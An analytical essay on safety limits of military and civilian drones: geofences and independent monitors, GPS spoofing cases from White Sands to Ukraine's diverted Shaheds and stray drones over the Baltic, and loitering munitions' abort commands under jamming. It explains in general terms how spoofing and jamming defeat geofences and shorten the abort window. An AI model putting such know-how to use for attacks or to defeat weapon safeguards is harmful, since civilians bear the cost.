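DroneXL (2026) explains that the Air Force separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely from the mission software that selects manoeuvres and targets, so that companies can replace the mission software without disturbing the flight software. This may help with the return flight, the safer half of the problem, because a lost-link return routine in the flight software would survive a change of mission software. But the aircraft must also stop attacking at the moment it starts flying home, so both pieces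 of software must register that the link is lost. If The Register's account of the Fire Scout is right, that aircraft failed at a similar point, when a command arrived as another routine was about to take over.

Jamming could also trigger many jets' lost-link plans at once. If 50 jets head for the same waypoint at the same height, they may collide, and the enemy will know where to look for them. Separate routes and heights would reduce both dangers, but someone would have to keep 50 plans current while the fighters giving the orders are moving.

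## Geofences and false satellite positions

The runaway drones kept flying because their lost-link plans were wrong or their software did not follow the plans. A geofence should stop such a flight at a fixed line, whatever the cause. It works without the radio link to the operator but requires the vehicle's true position, which most drones get from satellite signals that an enemy can block or forge.

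### When to order the turn

Before the flight, the crew enters the boundary as a polygon, usually with a minimum and a maximum height. Many times a second during the flight, the software estimates the vehicle's position, checks whether that position is inside the polygon, and predicts where the vehicle will be shortly. If the vehicle would cross the boundary, the software orders a turn or a stop.

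Geofencing software commonly uses ray casting to check whether a vehicle is inside the polygon that marks the boundary. It draws a straight line from the vehicle to a point far outside the polygon and counts how many sides the line crosses. The vehicle is inside if the number is odd and outside if it is even. This works even for very irregular shapes.

The prediction is necessary because an aircraft cannot turn on the spot. Suppose a drone flies straight at the boundary at 50 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 30 metres, its controls take one second to respond, and it then banks at 45 degrees. The radius of its turn is

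*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan 45°) = 50² / 9.81 ≈ 255 metres.

The drone stops getting closer to the boundary once it has turned through 90 degrees, by which time it has advanced by one radius. The software must therefore order the turn at least

30 + (50 × 1) + 255 = 335 metres

before the line. At twice the speed, the distance is about 1,150 metres, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. A wind of 15 metres per second towards the boundary would add nearly 150 metres to the original 335, since the drone drifts throughout the turn.

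A fixed margin of 335 metres would make most of a small area unusable. In a square one kilometre wide, it would leave only a central square 330 metres wide, about a ninth of the area. But a drone that approaches the boundary at an angle of 30 degrees needs a margin of only about 90 metres. A geofence that accounts for heading can therefore let the drone use more of the area, with fewer needless stops.

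### A simple monitor over complex software

In an ordinary commercial drone, the geofence is part of the autopilot. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that the two share sensors, a processor and an operating system, so a failed autopilot can disable the geofence too. Stevens and Atkins (2016) also argue for separating the geofence from the autopilot in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*.

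A geofence that runs separately from the main software is an example of runtime assurance, in which a small program monitors a complex one and overrides it when it is about to break a fixed rule. The monitor only has to detect when the mission must end, not fly it. Engineers may be unable to verify all the complex software, but they only have to verify the monitor to trust that the rule will be enforced.

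NASA's Safeguard is a monitor of this kind, a self-contained unit for small and medium-sized drones with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. Safeguard sets a "terminate" boundary inside the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. The gap between the two is the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power to its motors. A warning boundary lies further in, at an operator-chosen multiple of that distance. Both gaps change during the flight.

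For example, a drone 50 metres up and moving at 10 metres per second would fall for about 3.2 seconds and travel 32 metres, ignoring air resistance. If the warning distance is set at 1.5 times that, the warning comes 48 metres from the hard boundary, while the autopilot can still try to turn away. If the drone comes within 32 metres of the boundary, Safeguard sends a signal that can cut the motors. Cutting them may be acceptable over an empty field, but near people the drone might also need a parachute.

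NASA's engineers wrote the main functions as formal specifications and proved mathematically that many of their components were correct. The proofs assume unlimited numerical precision, which computers don't have, so the engineers also ran the real code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. They checked that it disagreed with the specification only for points very close to an edge. Together, the proofs and tests are much stronger evidence that the code is correct than a few successful flights would be.

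Dill and colleagues cite the Fire Scout's flight towards Washington as an example of the hazard. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a set of NASA slides by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, uses the Shadow that flew from Arizona to Colorado. An independent monitor might well have ended both flights, because it would not have relied on the lost-link routine. But cutting the power to the Fire Scout, a helicopter weighing more than a tonne, would have caused a dangerous crash.

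The proofs cover whether a given position is inside a given polygon, but not whether the position or the polygon is correct. If the position is false, Safeguard, like any other geofence, will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. A separate satellite receiver protects against a failure of the autopilot's receiver, but both rely on the same satellites, so one set of forged signals can give both a false position.

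Safeguard's designers recognised this dependence and allowed for a second source of position data, which in their prototype was Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. This could work around a delivery depot, but an armed force would struggle to install transmitters around an enemy refinery. The flight tests took place near buildings that weakened the satellite signals, which is a different problem from forged signals that appear valid.

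### Why DJI removed its locks

A geofence can also warn the pilot without stopping the drone. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to sell drones that compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). From 13 January 2025, DJI replaced this restriction in the United States with warnings based on maps from the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

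DJI (2025) said that the update followed similar changes in the European Union in 2024 and matched the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rules, under which drones broadcast their identity and location. According to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025), pilots are now responsible for violations.

There is a reasonable case for warning drone pilots instead of locking their drones out of restricted areas. A manufacturer's map can be out of date, and a hard lock can keep a fire brigade's drone away from a fire beside an airport. The authorities can also trace a pilot who ignores a warning. The case is much weaker for weapons, because a munition that has lost its link has no pilot who can respond to a warning, and punishing someone after an attack on the wrong village does not undo it.

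### The White Sands experiment

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team tested whether forged satellite signals could take over a drone. The test, described in *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a surveillance drone weighing about ten pounds. The team transmitted from a hilltop about 620 metres away.

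The drone was hovering about 60 feet above the ground. It used a Kalman filter, a formula that weights each source by its expected accuracy, to combine satellite data with readings from motion sensors, a magnetic compass and an altimeter. *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, a later Scientific American article from the same laboratory, explains that satellite navigation usually dominates such a system because it is precise in all weather. The civilian signal is unencrypted, and at the time it carried nothing that a receiver could use to verify its origin.

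The drone's receiver began following the team's false signals, which closely matched the real ones. The team then made the receiver's calculated position drift. The autopilot corrected for the apparent drift by flying the drone the opposite way.

A geofence would not have intervened. If the false position drifts east at 5 metres per second, an autopilot holding position flies the drone west at the same speed. After a minute, the drone is 300 metres from where it started, but its calculated position has barely moved.

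In the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply. Only the altimeter measured its height, but the software also used the vertical speed reported by the satellite receiver to predict it. When the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, the autopilot flew it downwards. The altimeter, an apparently independent sensor, gave less protection than expected because the software combined its readings with the false data.

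The experiment showed that someone could briefly control a civilian drone with false signals, but not that capturing one is easy. The operator needed to know the drone's true position to within metres, in real time, and a safety pilot stood by in case it drifted out of control. Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to make a drone crash with false signals but hard to control it precisely. According to a university account carried by DefenceTalk, the team planned to try spoofing a moving drone from ten kilometres away the following year. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later analysed the theory and practice of such captures more fully in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014).

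The drone's maker, Adaptive Flight, said that the team had switched off a mode for flying without satellites, and described the conditions as "ideal", according to sUAS News' *Adaptive Flight works with University of Texas for GPS spoofing tests* (2012). Shepard and colleagues say the drone was in its standard configuration. Both could be true if the mode was optional, and the company had an interest in promoting the mode. The result applies only to drones that rely on civilian satellite signals.

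### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011, six months before the Texas experiment, Iran captured an RQ-170, an American surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the control link, which made the drone start flying home automatically, and then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran.

If the claim is true, jamming alone would have triggered the safeguard, and spoofing would have changed the drone's destination. The limited damage fits this account, but a fault that ended in a gentle crash could also explain it. Shepard and colleagues considered the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to forge. They mention a conjecture that Iran jammed those signals and the drone fell back on civilian ones. The University of Texas at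 Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* also treats the incident as a reason for concern, not as proof of spoofing.

The Texas experiment makes the Iranian account somewhat more plausible, but it involved a much simpler drone, hovering at close range with the owner's cooperation. The conjecture is still a useful warning to designers, because a weapon that switches to unprotected signals whenever it loses protected ones gives the enemy a reason to jam the protected ones.

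### Shaheds that never arrived

The war in Ukraine has provided far more cases, but under much less controlled conditions. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, which it calls Gerans. These fly long distances to preset coordinates and explode on impact. Ukraine shoots many of them down and transmits false satellite signals to divert others.

After each night's attack, the Ukrainian Air Force publishes a count that often includes drones it classes as "lost". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine repels Russia’s massive nighttime attack involving 78 drones* explains that these disappeared from radar, "presumably under the influence of electronic warfare". Later counts come from United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, Euronews (2024) and Janes:

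| Night ending | Drones and decoys launched | Shot down | Lost or diverted | Share lost or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | 78 | 60 | 15 | 19% |
| 26 November 2024 | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
| 17 June 2025 | 440 | 262 | 166 | 38% |

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, attributed the high figure in early December 2024 to better Ukrainian electronic warfare. According to United24 Media, the institute compared the 45 percent lost that night with 22 percent in October. But one night is weak evidence of a trend, and the Air Force can seldom know why a drone vanished. A drone may have had a mechanical fault or flown too low for radar. Many are decoys, which may run out of fuel. In one attack in December 2025, 196 of 466 Shahed-type drones were decoys, according to Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking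 Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025). The Air Force reported that it had "shot down or suppressed" 417 drones that night, a category too broad to show how many it had diverted.

Drones that turn up in Belarus provide better evidence, because their targets are in Ukraine. The monitoring group Belarusian Hajun counted 151 Shaheds in Belarus in November 2024, according to Warrior Maven. The site also quoted an analyst who explained that spoofing pushes a drone off course gradually rather than turning it straight round. A small change is enough, since a 10-degree heading error puts a drone about 50 kilometres off course after 300 kilometres.

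Even this evidence is mixed. On the night of 6 December 2024, the monitors counted at least ten drones in Belarus, while the Ukrainian Air Force reported two. The Kyiv Independent adds that the ten reportedly entered from Russia, so some may have been following a planned route. Most lost drones must also have come down outside Belarus, because United24 Media reported 43 drones sent there over 24–26 November, fewer than half the number Ukraine said it had diverted in the 26 November attack alone.

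Spoofing almost certainly diverts some Shaheds, and probably many. But the official totals are best read as an upper limit on how many are diverted, and they don't show where those drones explode. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* says launches peaked at about 1,100 a week within six months of September 2024. If 40 percent of those went astray, 440 drones a week would come down in places neither side had chosen.

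### Strays over the Baltic

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up attacks on Russia's oil ports near Estonia and Finland, and some of its drones went off course. Within about 48 hours in March, one crashed in Lithuania, another exploded in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in Estonia and that air defences intercepted none of the three. Days later, another drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

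These drones had no consistent safe state when they missed their targets, since one exploded and another left a live warhead that police had to deal with. Russian drones had caused similar problems in 2025. In July, a Gerbera carrying two kilograms of explosive came down on a military training ground in Lithuania, about 100 kilometres inside NATO territory. In September, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026).

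Officials disagree about why Ukrainian drones stray into NATO countries. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman says in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) that Russia redirects them on purpose. Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. According to Military Times, it is unclear whether Russia steers the drones towards NATO countries or sends them off course by jamming signals to protect its ports.

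Ordinary jamming could explain the distances. A drone without satellite navigation can hold a compass heading but may not be able to measure how far the wind is pushing it. A crosswind of 25 kilometres an hour would carry it 50 kilometres sideways in two hours. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, so small errors had time to grow. A recording of the drone's calculated position could help settle whether it was jammed or spoofed, since successful spoofing, unlike jamming, would leave no gap in the recording.

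A geofence along the Estonian border would not reliably have prevented these incidents. Jamming would leave the drone with no position to check against the fence, and spoofing could make it appear to be over Russia. A time limit would not be precise enough. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour takes six hours and 40 minutes. A 10 percent allowance for headwinds adds 40 minutes, enough to fly another 100 kilometres, which is twice the distance from Ust-Luga to Auvere.

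Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, asked Ukraine to keep its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", which is effectively a request for a wider buffer. This is probably the most dependable remedy, but the Russian ports are close to the border, which limits how wide the buffer can be.

The stray drones also had political consequences. After drones entered Latvia on 7 May and one crashed near an oil depot in Rezekne, Latvia's defence minister and prime minister both resigned. On 19 May a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

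The problem continued into November, when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone at another intruder later that month, but its military could not say where the intruder came from or whether it had been destroyed.

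### Navigating without trusted satellites

The oldest alternative to satellite navigation is inertial navigation. Sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up these measurements to work out how far it has moved from a known starting point. A distant transmitter cannot jam this calculation, but small errors accumulate. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the position error after time *t* is roughly

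½*bt*².

For a cheap sensor with an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error reaches 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The formula leaves out errors in measuring rotation, which add to the total, and holds only for fairly short flights. A geofence that falls back on inertial navigation therefore needs a buffer that widens with time. If the drone was five kilometres from the boundary when it lost its satellite position, the uncertainty would equal that distance after about 17 minutes.

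A camera can limit this drift by comparing the ground below with stored images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that developed an optical system after its earlier anti-jamming device became obsolete within three months. The system allows a drone to continue when jamming has cut off all its radio and satellite links. Russia has adopted a similar method. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, quotes a Ukrainian adviser who says that Gerans can navigate using stored terrain images. Visual navigation is hard to disrupt by radio, but cloud, darkness, snow or open water can leave the camera with no features to match.

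Encrypted military signals and authenticated civilian ones are harder to forge because the sender needs a secret key. But they do not prevent jamming, and authentication may be slow. Shepard and colleagues noted that the civilian schemes proposed in 2012 would have verified each satellite's signal only once every five minutes, long enough for a drone to fly well outside its area.

A receiver can also check for physical signs of a false signal. Suitable antennas can detect that signals from a single false transmitter all arrive from one direction, rather than from across the sky as real satellite signals do. A simple power meter can detect a very strong false signal but may miss one only slightly stronger than the real one. None of these methods is foolproof, so Shepard and colleagues recommended testing navigation systems against four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory. A system would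 pass if it resisted or detected each attack. They proposed requiring the test only for civilian drones above 18 pounds, so the ten-pound drone they had just captured would have been exempt.

### When the sensors disagree

If two sources give different positions, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three sources, the software can use the position that most of them support, provided that no single fault can corrupt two of them. Two satellite receivers and an inertial unit do not meet this condition, because one forged signal can corrupt both receivers. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors, so a false satellite position that drifts slowly can introduce errors into the inertial position needed to detect it.

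The designer also has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate between the satellite position and the inertial estimate. With the cheap sensor above, the two could differ by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes even when the satellite position is correct. If the software tolerates that much, it may accept a false position that is well over a kilometre out, but a tighter limit will make it reject good satellite data and end missions needlessly. A camera that recognises a road junction can narrow the gap, which is a strong reason to combine different kinds of sensor.

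When the disagreement is too large to ignore, a cautious design would treat the weapon as inside the boundary only if every credible source places it inside. It should require stronger evidence to attack than to choose a heading. Suppose the satellite receiver places a munition 600 metres inside the eastern edge of its area and the inertial unit places it 200 metres outside. The munition should not attack, because it may be outside its area. But it can safely turn west, since that takes it further inside if the satellite receiver is right and back across the boundary if the inertial unit is right. It can then search for a landmark until low fuel, its time limit or growing uncertainty about its position ends the mission.

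If a munition must turn away whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy can stop it by jamming or spoofing them. Over Ukraine, where interference is common, a munition that followed this rule would seldom reach its target. Military users therefore have a good reason to buy cameras and better inertial sensors, which would also keep a geofence in the right place, but less reason to want the rule.

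## Loitering munitions and the abort command under jamming

Unlike larger drones, most loitering munitions cannot fly home and land after losing their control link. The attacker therefore loses the munition as well as the target if it is programmed to break off the attack when the link is lost. If it is programmed to continue, the operator cannot abort in the last seconds of the dive, when the camera gives its clearest view.

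### Four weapons and their limits

The radar-hunting Harpy has no documented abort command. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, report that it works in complete autonomy after launch. The crew chooses an area, and the munition flies there and switches on a radar-detecting sensor. Stored rules may set which kind of radar it attacks first and what it attacks if it finds none of that kind. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" in *HARPY* (2025) and advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the radars are.

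The Harop, a later weapon based on the Harpy, adds a camera and a radio link to an operator. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the operator can break off an attack until a few seconds before impact. The operator can then order the munition to circle again, destroy itself or, in some cases, return to base. But the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences, so whether anyone can call it off depends on the mode its crew has selected.

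The American Switchblade 300 is a loitering munition small enough to carry in a soldier's backpack. Its operator watches the camera picture, chooses a target and sends the munition into a dive. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, calls the abort command a "wave-off". William Nichols, who ran the US Army's programme, told C4ISRNET (2015) that the operator can pull back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation to make the munition climb away and attack something else. The operator can also blow it up in flight, which is the usual way to dispose of one whose battery is running out, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*.

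Brimstone, a British missile launched from aircraft, searches for its own targets as loitering munitions do, but it does not loiter. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, explains that the crew enters a target position and three distances. The missile's radar starts searching at the first distance and stops at the second. If the missile has found nothing, it destroys itself at the third. Nobody can intervene after launch in this mode, so the crew has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly troops are in the search area.

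| Weapon | Limit of area | Limit of time | Abort after launch | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Area set before launch | More than 2.5 hours, or 9 for a newer version | None documented | Probably self-destructs, as most such munitions do |
| Harop | Area set before launch | 6 to 9 hours | Until a few seconds before impact, if supervised | Operator can order self-destruction |
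| Switchblade 300 | Operator steers it, within radio range | About 20 minutes | Until about four seconds before impact | Operator can destroy it in flight |
| Brimstone | Start and stop distances for the search | Roughly a minute | None in its autonomous mode | Self-destructs at a set distance |

Brimstone's flight time is an estimate based on the supersonic speed and range of up to 20 kilometres given in CSIS's profile. In one minute, a bus at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 800 metres, so it could still enter the search area after the crew's check. Over the Harop's nine hours, that check would become useless. Brimstone, like the American anti-radar missile HARM, has less need of an abort command because its flight is short.

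LOCAAS was a small autonomous US munition that could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, recounts its history in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A radio link would have let a person intervene, but Work says it would also have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

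### What the manufacturers claim

Manufacturers tend to describe the abort command more generously than their customers do. AeroVironment said in *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020) that operators of the larger Switchblade 600 could abort "at any time". Janes quotes IAI as promising "control up to the last moment" over its Mini Harpy. The Army's cutoff of four seconds before impact for the Switchblade 300 and Boulanin and Verbruggen's "few seconds" for the Harop are more believable, because any aircraft needs some room to pull out of a dive.

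IAI's *HAROP* (2025) claims "immunity to GNSS jamming", meaning jamming of satellite navigation, not of the control link. It does not explain what a supervised Harop does when it can no longer receive its operator's commands, although this determines whether the weapon stops or carries on.

Nichols told C4ISRNET that the wave-off had prevented civilian casualties "on more than a dozen occasions". He was in a position to know, but he was also responsible for the programme, and he gave no details of the incidents. He was comparing the Switchblade with mortars and other weapons that have no operator in control, so some of the casualties he counted as prevented might never have happened anyway. His statement is reasonable evidence that soldiers used the command in Afghanistan, but he did not say how often operators tried to wave off an attack and failed, so the success rate is unknown.

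Brimstone has better numbers. The Royal Air Force fired 22 in its evaluation trials and hit with 21, according to Mulholland, who was presenting his own service's weapon. A missile with a true hit rate of 80 percent would do that well about one time in 20. CSIS reports a hit rate of over 98 percent in Libya in 2011. By then the RAF also had a version with a laser seeker, which lets a person guide the missile onto a target, so the Libyan figure does not measure the autonomous mode alone. Neither figure measures how reliably Brimstone self-destructs when it finds no target.

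An abort command also helps only if the operator wants to use it. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, reportedly with an operator supervising each attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen list six military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. If the reports are right, an operator could have aborted the attack on the bus but chose to hit it.

### The last seconds of a dive

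Suppose a munition dives vertically from 1,000 metres at 80 metres per second. The dive lasts 12.5 seconds. If the munition can pull out with an acceleration of three times gravity, it needs

80² / (3 × 9.81) ≈ 217 metres

of height to level off. At 80 metres per second it covers that distance in 2.7 seconds, so the abort command has to arrive within the first 9.8 seconds. If the delays in the radio link and the operator's reaction take four seconds in all, the operator can prevent a collision only with something that comes into view in the first 5.8 seconds.

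Now suppose the enemy has a jammer beside the target. The operator's transmitter is 10 kilometres away and 100 times as powerful. When the munition is *d* metres from the target, the jammer's signal is

(1,000 / *d*)²

times as strong as the operator's. The two are equal at 1,000 metres, but at 500 metres the jammer is four times as strong. If the munition's receiver can cope with no more than that, the link fails over the last 500 metres and no command can arrive in the final 6.25 seconds. After the same four-second delay, the operator can respond only to something that appears in the first 2.25 seconds. The jammer has cut the useful part of the dive by about 60 percent.

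Hills can have the same effect without a jammer, because a munition that dives behind a ridge loses its line of sight to the operator's antenna. With a jammer, though, the operator may still receive video after the munition stops receiving commands. The jammer is close to the munition's receiver but about 10 kilometres from the operator's, so it interferes much less with the video signal. The operator might watch the munition hit a bus while sending abort commands that it cannot receive.

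A loitering munition can disarm its warhead faster than it can pull out of an attack. The Army's January 2022 requirements, reproduced by GlobalSecurity in *Switchblade*, call for the munition to disarm automatically when the operator waves it off. An abort command that comes too late to prevent the impact might therefore still prevent the explosion, if the munition receives it.

The same requirements suggest that an operator can have less than two seconds to decide whether to abort. The camera must let the operator recognise a person by day from at least 250 metres. The current Switchblade 300 has a sprint speed of 161 kilometres an hour, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025), and at that speed it covers 250 metres in 5.6 seconds. If the last chance to abort comes four seconds before impact, the operator has 1.6 seconds to decide. For a vehicle at night, where the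 required recognition distance is 200 metres, the operator has about half a second.

These are minimum requirements, and the Army's higher target of 500 metres would leave about seven seconds by day. The operator may also have seen the target clearly before the dive. AeroVironment offers an attack straight from orbit that keeps the camera on the target throughout, which helps more than a faster radio would. But telling whether a person is a soldier is much harder than recognising a person, and the requirements set no distance at which the operator must be able to do it.

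### Onboard guidance and glass fibre in Ukraine

Jamming in Ukraine has made the last seconds of an attack an engineering problem for both sides. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of their strike missions, according to CSIS's 2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy*. A small attack drone can take three to six people to operate, including a pilot who steers it using its camera feed. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these drones fall out of the sky or drift off course. This ends the attack needlessly, and it is also a poor safe state because the warhead lands wherever the drone falls.

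One response to jamming is onboard terminal guidance. While the link still works, the operator marks the target on the screen. The drone's computer stores the target's appearance, searches each new camera frame for the closest match and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone can then finish the attack without the operator. A more advanced version recognises a type of target, such as a tank, and can suggest one to the operator. If the software can also attack a target that nobody has chosen, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

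With onboard tracking, the operator can still call off the attack if the link survives. But the drone no longer needs the link to hit, and if it attacks after losing contact, the operator can no longer change the decision made before the dive. In the 6.25 seconds without a link in the example above, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 87 metres and could pull up beside the target. The tracker can also fail, for instance by switching to a similar vehicle when smoke briefly hides the right one.

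CSIS says automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine. It is less clear how many drones choose their own targets. CSIS calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous", yet also says nobody has fielded a drone that can handle an entire mission by itself. Both can be true if the V2U can pick a target but needs people for other parts of the mission. If a V2U selects a target without a link to an operator, no one can cancel the attack.

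The American company AeroVironment is changing the Switchblade's radio link because of the war, one of its vice-presidents says in Warrior Maven's *Tank Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal Multi Domain*. He adds that the drone can fly without satellite navigation if the operator has a video link and knows the terrain. An enemy that jams both satellite navigation and the radio link therefore takes away this back-up along with the abort command.

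Another AeroVironment weapon, the Red Dragon, has a radio for "limited interaction" at critical moments, according to The War Zone's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*. A company official says the operator can always redirect it by sending a new mission. This probably includes changing the mission in flight, but only while the radio works.

Fibre-optic control avoids jamming by replacing the radio link with a hair-thin glass fibre, which the drone unspools as it flies. Pulses of light in the fibre carry the picture to the operator and commands to the drone, even when the drone drops behind a hill. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed.

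The operator can still send the abort command as long as the fibre is intact. In the example above, this restores the 3.5 seconds lost to jamming. But a spool with 10 kilometres of fibre weighs a kilogram or more, which leaves less capacity for explosive or battery. The fibre can also catch on trees and wreckage, and a sharp turn to avoid a bystander may snap it. A break cuts the link just as jamming does, so the designer still needs to specify what the munition does when it loses contact.

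Fibre suits short-range attacks near the front. A Harop cannot realistically trail a fibre for hundreds of kilometres, and neither can the long-range drones that both sides send at each other's refineries and power stations. To defeat jamming on these flights, designers have to improve the radio link or have the weapon carry out more of the attack without an operator. The abort command is therefore easier to preserve where soldiers are fighting at close range than on long flights over towns.

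### One hundred munitions

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and jamming cuts the links to 60 of them. If those 60 continue, 70 percent (42) hit the intended target, 5 percent (3) hit the wrong person or object, and the rest explode harmlessly. Stopping all 60 would prevent the 3 unintended engagements but also give up the 42 intended hits. All the rates in this example are invented.

Heavier jamming changes the totals as follows:

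| Links lost, out of 100 | Hits forfeited by stopping | Unintended engagements prevented by stopping | Launches needed for 70 hits if lost links mean stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1 | 125 |
| 60 | 42 | 3 | 250 |
| 90 | 63 | 4.5 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that munitions with a working link also hit 70 percent of the time. As jamming gets worse, an army whose munitions stop when they lose their link needs more of them. If it loses 90 percent of its links, it needs ten times as many as an army whose munitions carry on. Heavier jamming therefore increases the value of continuing, but it does not improve accuracy, because the ratio of wrong hits to right ones among the munitions that continue is always 5 to 70, or 1 to 14.

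The ratio could get worse, because the same jamming may also disrupt navigation. If the rate of correct hits fell to 50 percent and the rate of wrong hits rose to 10 percent, the 60 munitions would produce 30 correct hits and 6 wrong ones, or one wrong hit for every five correct ones.

The comparison also depends on how many mistaken attacks operators abort when they have a link. Suppose they abort most of them, so that only 1 percent of attacks made with a link hit an unintended target. To get 70 hits, an army whose weapons carry on after losing the link launches 100 munitions and causes about 3.4 unintended engagements. An army whose weapons stop launches 250 and causes one, so it uses 150 more munitions to prevent about 2.4 unintended engagements. If operators were no better than the munition's software, both armies would cause five, and stopping would not reduce unintended engagements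 for a given number of hits.

Stopping can also cause harm. In the second army, 150 munitions lose their links and have to destroy themselves. If 1 in 20 fails, seven or eight duds remain on the ground.

### The case for carrying on

In his CNAS paper, Work argues that once a person has deliberately decided to carry out a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it without further supervision. Armies have always used weapons this way, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. He warns that requiring a person to be able to stop every weapon at every stage could push commanders towards less precise weapons, which might kill more civilians.

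This argument is serious where soldiers depend on the attack. If 42 enemy guns keep firing because 60 munitions stopped, the defenders may answer with artillery that scatters shells over a village. The three unintended engagements have to be compared with the harm from whatever the army does instead.

The comparison with a shell works well for a munition already diving at a confirmed target, but badly for one that has been circling for hours. A shell lands near where its crew aimed within a minute or two, so the crew's information is still fairly fresh. When a loitering munition finds a target long after launch, the person who launched it may know nothing about that target or who is standing beside it.

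People also make many of the mistakes that an abort command is supposed to prevent. In one analysis of Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, and people made most of those misidentifications. This weakens any claim that an operator guarantees safety, but it does not show that software would have done better, because the software did not face the same decisions. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition got worse quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The software has improved since, but targets are still much harder to recognize on a busy street than on open ground.

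### The case for stopping

The abort command matters legally because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but the duty to cancel such attacks is widely regarded as binding on every country.

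A munition that continues its attack after losing its link can make this duty impossible to fulfil. If a soldier raises his hands, or an ambulance stops beside a damaged tank, an operator who sees it must break off the attack. The tracking software still detects the same tank, so the munition continues towards it.

When a single link fails unexpectedly, the duty probably does not apply, because it arises only when the problem becomes apparent and an operator who has lost the picture has learned nothing new. Nor does the law ban shells and bombs that nobody can recall. This argument is much less convincing if an army expects to lose most of its links, because attackers must also take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon and plan its use. A crew that knows it will not control the last 500 metres has to consider before the dive who might come into view.

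The humanitarian case doesn't depend on perfect operators, because an abort command allows one person's mistake to be corrected during at least part of the dive. It is also the only way to stop munitions already on their way if a software flaw causes the repeated errors that worry Scharre. However, some soldiers may die because their own side's munitions stopped, and humanitarian arguments for stopping are less persuasive when they leave out those deaths.

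### Continuing only against a confirmed target

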